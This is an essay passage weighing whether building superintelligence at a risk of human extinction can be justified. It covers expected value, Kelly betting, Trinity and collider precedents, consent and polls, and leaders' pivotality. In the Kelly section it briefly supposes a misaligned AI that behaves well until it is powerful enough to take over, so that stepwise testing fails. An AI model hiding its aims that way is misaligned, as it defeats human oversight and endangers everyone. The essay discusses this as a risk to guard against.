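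## Whether expected value is the right rule when everyone is at stake

The thresholds and waiting times so far come from expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. Under Premise 4, this is the right way to judge the gamble unless a stricter standard applies. Some critics think expected value gives absurd importance to tiny chances of enormous losses. Others think it is too lenient, because it lets a large enough gain justify a serious risk of killing everyone.

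### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay the philosopher Blaise Pascal by magic if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected value of that promise is 100 happy days, while the money in the wallet is worth about one such day, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

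A more skeptical Pascal would do no better, because the mugger could promise more. Pascal would be safe only if his doubts always grew at least as fast as the promises, as they do at first, when the mugger offers money. He sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times what he gives, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much.

Acting on such a small probability seems foolish, but rules that avoid this mistake tend to cause others. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. The next ticket has about a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so refusing seems too timid. After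 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting a number of years with 50,000 zeros, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every rule for ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, giving up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. It may be timid, sometimes refusing to accept a slightly lower chance of winning however much larger the prize becomes. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

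Expected value is reckless unless there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) calls nearly the same view "fanaticism". On this view, however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some more extreme disaster is worse.

Timidity is also hard to accept, though it sounds more sensible. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. The change is clearly an improvement. After 1,000 improvements of this kind, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, but saves nobody in that other 1% of cases. A timid person may have to say that the final machine is no better than the original, even though every step improved it.

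Putting an upper limit on value also has the strange effect that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost nothing if life in some distant galaxy had already brought the universe's total close to that limit. Ignoring every probability below a threshold doesn't work either, because people can divide almost any event into less likely ones. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flood can be divided into ten thousand floods of slightly different depths, each with a probability of one in ten million. Beckstead and Thomas consider a revised rule that ignores only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, but still find it implausible.

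### Whether AI is a case of this kind

The journalist Dylan Matthews thought some people worried about AI were reasoning like Pascal. People at a conference had told him that reducing AI risk was enormously important even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small, and he doubted that anyone could tell whether that chance was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* compares safety work to volunteering in a US presidential campaign. A volunteer has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the election, but hardly anyone dismisses campaigning for that reason.

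Matthews has a point about small contributions, since nobody knows how a $1,000 donation changes the extinction probability. But the surveys' median estimates of the danger itself ranged from 0.38% to 10%, while Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion. Even a decision that lowered the extinction probability by only a hundredth of a percentage point would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone, ten times the campaign volunteer's best odds.

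If only people now alive count, the loss from extinction is at most eight billion lives. A risk of 10⁻³⁰ then has an expected loss of practically zero, so people who follow expected value can ignore it without a special rule for small probabilities. With the largest estimates of the future population, however, even tiny probabilities can carry large expected losses. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magician with a stranger in a pub who wants a free pint and appeals to the minute but realistic chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. Someone who argues against superintelligence only on behalf of people now alive does not have to answer the stranger's argument.

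The devil's tickets resemble the promise of superintelligence more than its danger. In Bostrom's simplest model, people should accept a risk of up to 97% for a life of 1,400 years. The break-even risk rises to 99.996% for a million years and 99.999996% for a billion. A long enough promised life would therefore justify a launch that is almost certain to kill everyone. Bostrom's version with diminishing value leads to the same result at longer lifespans, because the value of a life still grows without limit. A cap on that value would prevent this. If no life could be worth more than ten ordinary ones, nobody should accept a risk above 90%.

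People routinely pay to avoid a 1% or 10% chance of a loss, and often pay more than the expected loss. The familiar objection to expected value therefore barely weakens the case against building superintelligence, and may weaken the case for it more.

### Rules stricter than expected value

Suppose a $400,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $400 a year, but many owners would pay $600 a year for insurance because losing the house would ruin them. Humanity cannot buy insurance against extinction, so it may have reason to be more cautious than expected value requires.

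One way to build in this caution is to give bad outcomes extra weight. Beckstead and Thomas describe a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which people adjust probabilities before using them to weight outcomes. A cautious person might square the chance of success, treating a 90% chance as 81%. In Bostrom's model, the break-even risk would then fall from 97% to 83% for a 1,400-year life, and from 33% to 18% for a gain of 20 years.

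Another way is to demand a margin for error. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the benefits of a dangerous step should exceed its risks by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, because the calculation itself may be wrong. If the expected years gained had to be ten times the expected years lost, the break-even risk for a 20-year gain would fall from 33% to just under 5%. For a 1,400-year life it would still be 77%. A tenfold margin therefore makes a large difference when the gain is modest, but it cannot rule out a gamble when the promised gain is enormous.

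### Betting everything, again and again

A stronger argument for caution comes from gambling. Suppose someone has $1,000 and can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, doubling or losing the stake on each toss. Betting everything on heads raises the gambler's expected wealth by 50% per toss, to $3.3 million after 20 tosses. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and the chance of winning all 20 tosses is 1 in 315. All of the expected value comes from that one case, in which the gambler has about $1 billion.

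A gambler who stakes half the money each time has a lower expected total but a much better chance of getting rich. In a typical run, with 15 wins and 5 losses, $1,000 becomes $13,700. The physicist John Kelly published the general rule in 1956. For a bet at even odds, the best fraction to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 50% in this case.

Civilization can bet in the same way. If people try ten new technologies that each have a 10% chance of causing a local disaster, they will probably suffer at least one disaster, but the benefits of the others can make up for it. If each of the ten instead has a 10% chance of causing extinction, humanity has only a 35% chance of surviving them all. Yet someone who follows expected value might accept all ten bets, because if each success tripled the value of the future, together they would multiply its expected value by more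 than 20,000. On this argument, people should take many risks with new technology but never one that could cause extinction.

The argument applies better to repeated bets than to a single one. Someone who stakes everything on one toss and then stops has a 75% chance of doubling their money, and the near-certain ruin of a long series is irrelevant to them. The comparison with the ruined gambler is fair only if each generation of AI brings a new risk of extinction.

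Kelly's rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, so it is also not really a rival to expected value. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, someone following the rule would refuse any bet with any chance of total ruin, whatever the prize. Humanity could not follow it, since almost any action has some minute chance of causing a global catastrophe.

Developers might try to divide the gamble into smaller ones by building slightly more capable systems one at a time and going further only if the last one did no harm. This is a sensible way to use Kelly's advice, but it works only if early failures are visible and survivable. If a misaligned system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over, the developers would have been making one large bet while it looked like a series of small ones.

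### The Faust parameter

People can set a maximum acceptable risk instead of changing how they weigh gains and losses. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson put his "Faust parameter", the highest risk he would accept, at up to 2%. At today's population, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

Häggström describes the 2% as a risk accepted in exchange for a chance that AI will save humanity from other dangers. But in the original post, Aaronson defined the parameter as the risk of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He hoped, for example, that AI might explain consciousness or find the correct quantum theory of gravity.

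The argument about other dangers is closer to what Aaronson wrote two weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he pointed out that the 2% had been the risk he would tolerate, not a forecast. He then estimated a probability, also about 2%, that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it about as likely, or perhaps more likely, that the race would play a central part in saving humanity. Even without AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other threats.

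This argument does not require any special limit on risk. If other dangers had a 10% chance of causing extinction and AI would remove a third of that risk, building an AI with a 2% extinction risk of its own would lower the total to about 8.5%. If the AI's own risk were 10%, the total would rise to about 16%. In either case, people might get the same protection at a lower risk by waiting.

Aaronson has not given a strong reason to think that AI is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he wrote that he could imagine GPT-5 leading to the world's rescue as easily as to its end, and did not see why the second story was a thousand times more likely. That is a fair objection to extreme confidence in doom, but being able to imagine both stories does not make them equally probable.

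### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The physicists of the Manhattan Project had to consider a risk to everyone before they tested the first atomic bomb. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Edward Teller, at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, raised the possibility that the explosion would start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and if that energy made enough other nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread through the air.

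Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards headed the Los Alamos laboratory, called this "a terrible possibility" and took it to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, the physicist Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. Bethe told this story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes in full. Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

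For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to produce more energy than it lost. Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist found that hot electrons would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, even under deliberately exaggerated assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. The margin of safety shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than the ones they were considering could heat enough air to those temperatures.

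They nevertheless ended their report by requesting further work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", and this request worries Häggström. But he dates the report to 1946, the year after the test, so its last line is poor evidence of what the people in charge knew in July 1945.

Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the matter before the test, and called the idea "absolute nonsense". His only worry during the explosion was that a component he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi invited bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe said this was a joke to relieve the tension. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, agrees that Konopinski had shown ignition to be impossible. Bethe had been less dismissive in public soon after the war, when he called people's concern about a chain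 reaction in air or water "very well taken" and thought it needed detailed examination (Bethe, 1946).

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article in *The American Weekly* based on an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

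The evidence for this limit is weak. It comes from a single magazine article by Buck, published 14 years after the test. Konopinski's calculation compared energy gains with losses and did not produce a probability. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, who had never seen the detailed calculations. Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer Really Worry About Setting the Atmosphere on Fire?* quotes the historian Richard Rhodes dismissing the story as an urban myth. The physicist Adrian Kent disagrees in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He found no sign that Compton ever corrected the article, and infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported.

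Both sides could be right, since Compton may have told Buck about a limit of three in a million even though no physicist had calculated that the risk was just below it. If he did set that limit, it was more than 6,000 times stricter than Aaronson's 2%. At today's population, a risk of three in a million means 24,000 expected deaths.

Compton had been less careful earlier, when he approved the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a University of Chicago football field, although he knew that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he later explained that he had not asked the university's president because the president could only have said no, and would have been wrong.

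The reason for taking the risk had also changed by the time of the test. Compton had weighed the bomb against a Nazi victory, but Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July the project's leaders would not postpone the test because of President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. People who accept a risk to beat one opponent can easily keep taking it after that opponent is defeated.

Saunders would have accepted the Trinity test because the evidence that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere was overwhelming, but thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. Among the kinds of evidence AI developers might offer, Saunders ranks a well-understood theory that allows precise estimates, as in nuclear physics, near the top. A general impression of safety after limited use ranks at the bottom. Saunders doubts that AI developers will be able to match the Manhattan Project's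 standard of evidence, even though, by their own estimates, many of them are taking a larger risk.

### The dispute over colliders

Public concern about a physics experiment arose again around 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York. Some people feared that its collisions could create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Wit Busza and colleagues reviewed the danger for the laboratory. They gave theoretical reasons to think it was negligible and pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The Moon's survival puts an upper limit on the risk even if the theory is wrong.

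Kent objected that these limits were too high to be reassuring on their own. The most cautious one in the review allowed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. Another team of physicists put the risk below 2 in 100 million, which still allowed for 120 expected deaths. A laboratory could hardly get permission for an ordinary experiment expected to kill that many people. Kent argued that a policy consistent with the rules on radiation would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

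However, the real risk can be far below an upper limit, and Busza's team had good theoretical reasons to think it was. Kent's criticism applies only to people who thought the limits from cosmic rays were enough without the theory. The collider opened in 2000 and ran safely for about a quarter of a century. Two residents of Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop the larger one near Geneva, which has also run safely. These safety records are weak evidence that the decisions were careful, since nobody would have been left to report a disaster.

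AI developers have no reliable theory of what happens when a civilization builds superintelligence, and no natural record of it comparable to the cosmic-ray evidence for collider safety. They therefore cannot show that the probability of extinction is below 1 in 100,000, a limit that Kent considered far too lax.

### Limits for nuclear plants and aircraft

Governments set numerical limits for more familiar dangers. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of accidental death, or about one death a year per two million residents. American and European regulators require that any failure likely to destroy a large airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

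The nuclear limit is easier to compare with p, because both are one person's chance of being killed. A 10% extinction risk over a decade is about 1% a year, or 20,000 times the limit. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the period, is about 100 times the limit.

In some ways, the comparison with aviation understates the problem with superintelligence. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and airlines fix it, and much of aviation's safety comes from such investigations, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Engineers can also test aircraft parts until they break and combine the measured failure rates, which gives them some basis for claiming a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Superintelligence has no parts with known failure rates, so a developer could announce the same limit without being able to show that a system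 met it.

In another way the comparison is too harsh. A reactor supplies electricity that other power plants could also supply, and it does not prevent deaths from cancer or old age. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, which is 15,000 times the nuclear limit. A technology that could prevent most of those deaths might justify a much higher risk than a power plant, just as doctors accept risks in heart surgery that they would not accept in a vaccine. However, the benefit to weigh against the risk is only what people would lose by waiting for a safer version.

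Strict limits can also lead to deaths. Aaronson argues that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s made it so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause the present climate crisis. A strict limit on AI could similarly delay cures for diseases that are killing people now. But countries that rejected nuclear power could still build reactors later, and a decision to delay superintelligence could also be reversed, unless some other danger destroyed civilization first.

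## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

Suppose a chemist discovers a drug that would give everyone in a town 20 more years of life, but has a 1% chance of killing them all. If each resident has 40 years left, the drug raises that to 59.4 years on average (0.99 × 60). The chemist pours it into the reservoir without telling anyone. The gamble was a good one for every resident, and many might have accepted it. Most people would still say the chemist had no right to take that gamble for them, even if everyone survived.

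Break-even risks and safety limits help to decide whether building superintelligence is a good gamble, but not whether a company may take it for eight billion people who were never asked. Even someone who judges actions only by their consequences can object to the chemist, because people who act secretly on their own calculations are often wrong and nobody gets the chance to correct them. But if people have a right to decide which risks to run with their own lives, the chemist did wrong even with a correct calculation.

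### A veto for everyone, or for no one

Medicine deals with this problem through informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this doctrine became dominant during the 20th century, replacing "doctor knows best" with the idea that patients are in charge of their own care. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Altman would need the same kind of consent before risking other people's lives.

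However, a resident who refuses the drug denies it to the whole town, because everyone drinks the same water, unlike a patient who refuses an operation and decides mainly for one person. Häggström takes this problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone affected a veto would block almost every project that affects many people, and would have stopped the technological progress that made the world richer. If people have no veto, Hansson would not call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

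Hansson also objects that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have a say in developing the alternatives. For example, a vote on whether to build superintelligence now at a 10% risk of extinction would leave out the option of waiting ten years to lower the risk to 5%.

Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent and asks for collective, democratic consent. In 2025 he wrote that this would require election campaigns centered on AI risk and voters well informed about it, and that neither existed. He thinks the companies need such consent even if nobody dies, since success would disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society. In 2026 he asked for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" and accused Bostrom of elitism for not mentioning consent.

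Approval by a national electorate is very different from approval by a majority of the world. The United States, where most of the leading companies are, has only about 4% of the world's people, and nobody has ever organized a worldwide vote. Even a world majority would not solve Hansson's problem. If 60% of humanity accepted the risk, more than three billion people would still face it without having agreed, including many children too young to vote. Democracies do impose risks on outvoted minorities, for instance when they go to war, but the survivors of a war can vote the government out, which would be impossible after extinction.

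The companies have done little to seek even a weaker form of consent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework a score of zero for public consultation, having found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable. AI became an issue in the 2026 American midterm elections, but the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) mentions the prominence of data centers in those races, which is a different issue from the risk of extinction.

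### Driving a car and spreading flu

Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who object to the risk on grounds of rights are hypocritical. Drivers risk running someone over, and people with flu risk infecting those they talk to, yet they do not ask permission from everyone they endanger. Decker concludes that imposing a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself. In his view, critics who reply that the risk from AI is much larger are arguing about numbers, and so concede that only consequences matter.

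Philosophers of risk agree with Decker about everyday life. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, notes that a right not to be harmed seems to imply a right not to be put at risk of harm, but that such a right, if unqualified, would be implausible in any modern society. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* makes the same point about driving. It adds that nobody has found a credible way to set a probability below which the right no longer applies, and that any such limit should depend on the benefits.

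Decker's conclusion about numbers doesn't follow. Someone can believe in a right not to be shoved and still put up with some jostling on a crowded train, and caring how hard the shove is doesn't make them a consequentialist. The lack of an exact limit is a problem for borderline cases, and this is not one of them if p is anywhere near 1%. At 1%, the expected deaths would be 80 million, about as many as occur on the world's roads in 67 years.

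Apart from the size of the risk, driving differs from building superintelligence in how the risks and benefits are shared. Hansson thinks others may override a person's right not to be exposed to risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic roughly meets this condition. Pedestrians depend on ambulances and deliveries, and most of them also drive or ride in cars, so they endanger others about as much as others endanger them. AI developers expose billions of people to a risk that those people cannot impose in return. The developers would die too, and a cure for aging might benefit everyone, but nothing yet guarantees that the people who bear the risk would get it.

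People can reduce their exposure to ordinary dangers by staying home during a flu outbreak or living away from busy roads, but no individual could escape human extinction. Nuclear war is similar, and governments built nuclear weapons without asking the world's permission. That precedent supports Decker's position only if the governments were right not to ask.

The law also holds drivers responsible for the harm they cause. A driver who kills someone may go to prison, and an insurer may have to pay the victim's family. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that 72% of likely American voters want AI companies to be legally responsible for harms. Liability could make companies more careful about smaller disasters, but nobody would be left to enforce it after extinction, so any legal control over that risk has to come beforehand.

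Legislatures already impose such controls on drivers. They set speed limits, require licenses and can tighten the rules when too many people die. This is much closer to Häggström's collective consent than to a company deciding on its own. Decker's examples are a good argument against giving everyone a veto, but they don't justify a company bypassing the public altogether.

### People who cannot wait

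An 85-year-old with a failing heart has not agreed to a ten-year delay in building superintelligence. Old and sick people generally have more reason to hurry, as Bostrom found with his models. It seems unfair to require everyone's consent for companies to build superintelligence but not for governments to stop them.

A dying patient has a strong claim to take a dangerous drug, but not to have it put in the town's water supply. Superintelligence is unusual because nobody can accept the risk only for themselves.

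This is a convincing reply to a dying person who demands that a company build superintelligence. It is a less convincing defense of a government ban, because officials would be preventing other people from building something that might save lives. Whether humanity builds or waits, some people will be harmed by a choice they rejected, so individual consent cannot settle the matter. The people who would lose most from a delay and those who would lose most from a failed launch should both have a say in a collective decision.

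Age differences in opinion loosely fit this conflict of interests. The poll in the Los Angeles Times found more concern among Americans under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. But young people may simply be more worried about their jobs.

### Voters who misjudge the odds

Public opinion may be a poor guide to a danger that nobody has experienced. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quote James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis: "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." People think flying is more dangerous than driving, for example, though it is not. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thinks people's fear of AI has grown faster than their experience with it. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) cites a six-country poll in which a third of respondents had never or hardly ever used AI.

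Estimates of the danger also vary a lot from poll to poll. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% thought this almost certain. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of 3,543 Australians saw a risk of human extinction within 20 years. The polls differed in country, date and wording, so it is hard to know how much of the gap reflects real disagreement.

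No group would clearly judge better than the public. Experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty, and the companies have a financial interest in low estimates. Unfamiliarity with AI cannot explain all of the caution about it, since more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (described in Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

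Doctors must also respect a refusal they consider mistaken, as long as the patient understands the choice. That understanding is harder to reach with superintelligence. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people died in similar operations, but nobody can give voters a comparable figure for p. Voters could still decide without one, as patients sometimes must with experimental treatments.

### What people say when asked

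The most prominent demand for public consent is the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released it on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done ..." and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opposites such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). By June 2026 the institute had counted about 134,000 signatures.

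The Statement sets a stricter condition than Häggström does because it requires scientific agreement as well as public support. It does not say how to judge whether public support is strong enough. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" and said that the institute had asked, through a poll of 2,000 adults in the United States.

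Most polls ask whether AI should slow down, which reveals little about how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. A 2025 survey of 933 Australians asked about such trade-offs. The psychologist Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years alone would justify a 33% risk of extinction. The survey asked about catastrophe, which can fall well short of extinction, so these respondents were probably even more cautious than the comparison suggests. The result gives some support to Häggström's guess that most people would reject a 1% risk even for a much longer life, but the other half did not rule out the trade.

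In the same survey, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept even a 50-year delay. If catastrophe meant extinction, the ten-year delay would prevent 360 million expected deaths. But about 620 million people would die of other causes during those ten years, so if AI could prevent all of those deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Respondents may not have thought of this, or may have doubted that AI would save so many people. They may also care about humanity's survival for its own sake, which would support the critics who said Bostrom's model left that out.

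Polls on whether to build superintelligence at all have asked quite different questions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) briefly described superhuman AI to participants before asking when anyone should develop it. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked voters to choose between opposing statements. The institute campaigns for the policies that its polls found popular, so other pollsters' results are a useful check.

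A Public First poll for Politico asked people in six Western countries whether AI is already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether it should continue because of the large benefits, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a poll on proposed legislation, and LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* covers a British poll that distinguished pausing from stopping.

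| Pollster and date | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64% against developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever; 5% for developing it as quickly as possible | Future of Life Institute |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | 69% for prohibiting superintelligence until conditions are met | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
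| Public First, September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | 45–51% for a pause; 31–40% for continuing | IRTAFAX |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | 68% for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence; 25% against | Common Dreams |
| Opinium, September 2026 | UK adults | 37% for pausing the most powerful AI until safeguards are stronger; 18% for stopping altogether | LBC |
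| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | 64% think AI is developing too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slowly | Los Angeles Times |

People support slowing AI down much more than ending its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few of 2,051 American adults wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought their country had to develop it faster than China. The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so some of the 68% may have wanted only the pause.

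Answers also depend on what people expect to give up. Magyar Nemzet reports that in the six-country poll, 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept falling behind other countries if that made AI safe. But nearly half of Donald Trump's voters thought the United States should stay ahead even if this meant taking risks, according to IRTAFAX.

None of these polls tested Decker's belief that people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. A website by Kruger describes roughly this choice as an imaginary world vote, with a 90% chance of utopia, including unlimited lifespans, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Pollsters could put that question to a representative sample and vary the percentages. They would learn far more about how much risk people would accept than they would from another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

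Even a very good poll would not amount to consent, because respondents answer in a few minutes and nobody has to act on the result. But polls can be evidence against a claim that the public has already agreed, and in these polls only a minority want to press ahead. The results don't represent the world's population, since the countries surveyed contain only about 8% of it. None of those countries is poor, and Bostrom argues that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on superintelligence.

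## When one person's choice makes the difference

Even if no company has the right to take this gamble, the argument still depends on premise 5, that particular leaders' decisions can change p, the probability of extinction.

A leader is pivotal if their choice changes the outcome or its probability, given what everyone else will do. This includes how the others respond, so the estimate has to allow for rivals who would slow down, speed up or hire the leader's engineers. The leader's responsibility in expectation is

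(p if the leader goes ahead − p if the leader does not) × 8 billion lives.

Suppose the probability of extinction, p, is 20% if a company continues and 19.9% if it stops. Stopping would then prevent eight million of the 1.6 billion expected deaths. If stopping would instead raise p, the result is negative, and the leader would save more lives in expectation by continuing. The formula covers only extinction, so a leader whose decision to stop would also delay a cure for aging would have to count the deaths from that delay separately.

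Whether a person is pivotal depends on what would have happened without them, not just on their power or fame. The head of the largest AI company may make no difference by launching a dangerous system if a competitor would launch an equally dangerous one in the same week. A junior engineer could make an enormous difference by finding a fatal flaw that everyone else would have missed.

Whether a person is to blame is a separate question from whether their choice changed the outcome. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed the outcome, but hardly anyone would say that neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of one's own act, because people can also do wrong as members of a group that together causes harm. Shrader-Frechette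 (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that it is hard to assign responsibility to each member from the total effect of the group's acts. Parfit later changed his mind. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that he had been mistaken, and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

Two companies that launched equally deadly systems on the same day might therefore both deserve blame, even though either launch alone would have had the same result. But people have to decide before they know what others will do. If one shooter had a 10% chance of not firing, the other raised the victim's risk of death from 90% to 100% by firing.

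### "If I do not build it, someone else will"

Elon Musk once warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In June 2025 he said he had held back from building it until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the remark and says employees could reason the same way. An OpenAI researcher may think that OpenAI would destroy the world even without them, and that Google would do so even without OpenAI, so they might as well take the salary. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this is most people's main motive. They add that AI researchers now often mention China, though people did not give that reason when OpenAI began. Even if these reasons are insincere, they could still be correct.

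The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most people don't take this excuse very seriously, but that anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to refute. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* replies that almost anyone who worked in a death camp was replaceable, and that this did not make the work permissible. That is a convincing reason not to take part in an atrocity, but premise 5 is about what refusing would achieve, and the reply does not show that refusing would have saved anyone.

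Sometimes it does matter that someone else will step in. In another of Parfit's cases, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people can raise the lift by standing on a platform. If I were the fourth, my share would seem to be 25 lives saved. Or I could save ten other people elsewhere, and a fifth rescuer would take my place on the platform. I should save the ten, because then 110 people survive instead of 100.

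By the same reasoning, if a rival would do exactly the same work in a chief executive's place, the chief executive is not responsible for any expected deaths. But this doesn't give them a reason to build superintelligence either, because they could spend the next ten years on something that, like the rescuer's work, would not happen without them. Their remaining reasons to build it are mostly money, fame and curiosity.

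The excuse is much weaker when a person's contribution is small but real. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They later have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answers that a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. Adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction is similar, because it raises each person's chance of dying by only one in a thousand but does so for eight billion people.

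A bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans uneaten, unless another bandit comes instead. A leader therefore needs to be very sure of being replaced to use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, no matter who builds it, and a chief executive is 99.5% sure that a rival would build it otherwise. Stopping would still lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9%, which would save the same eight million lives in expectation.

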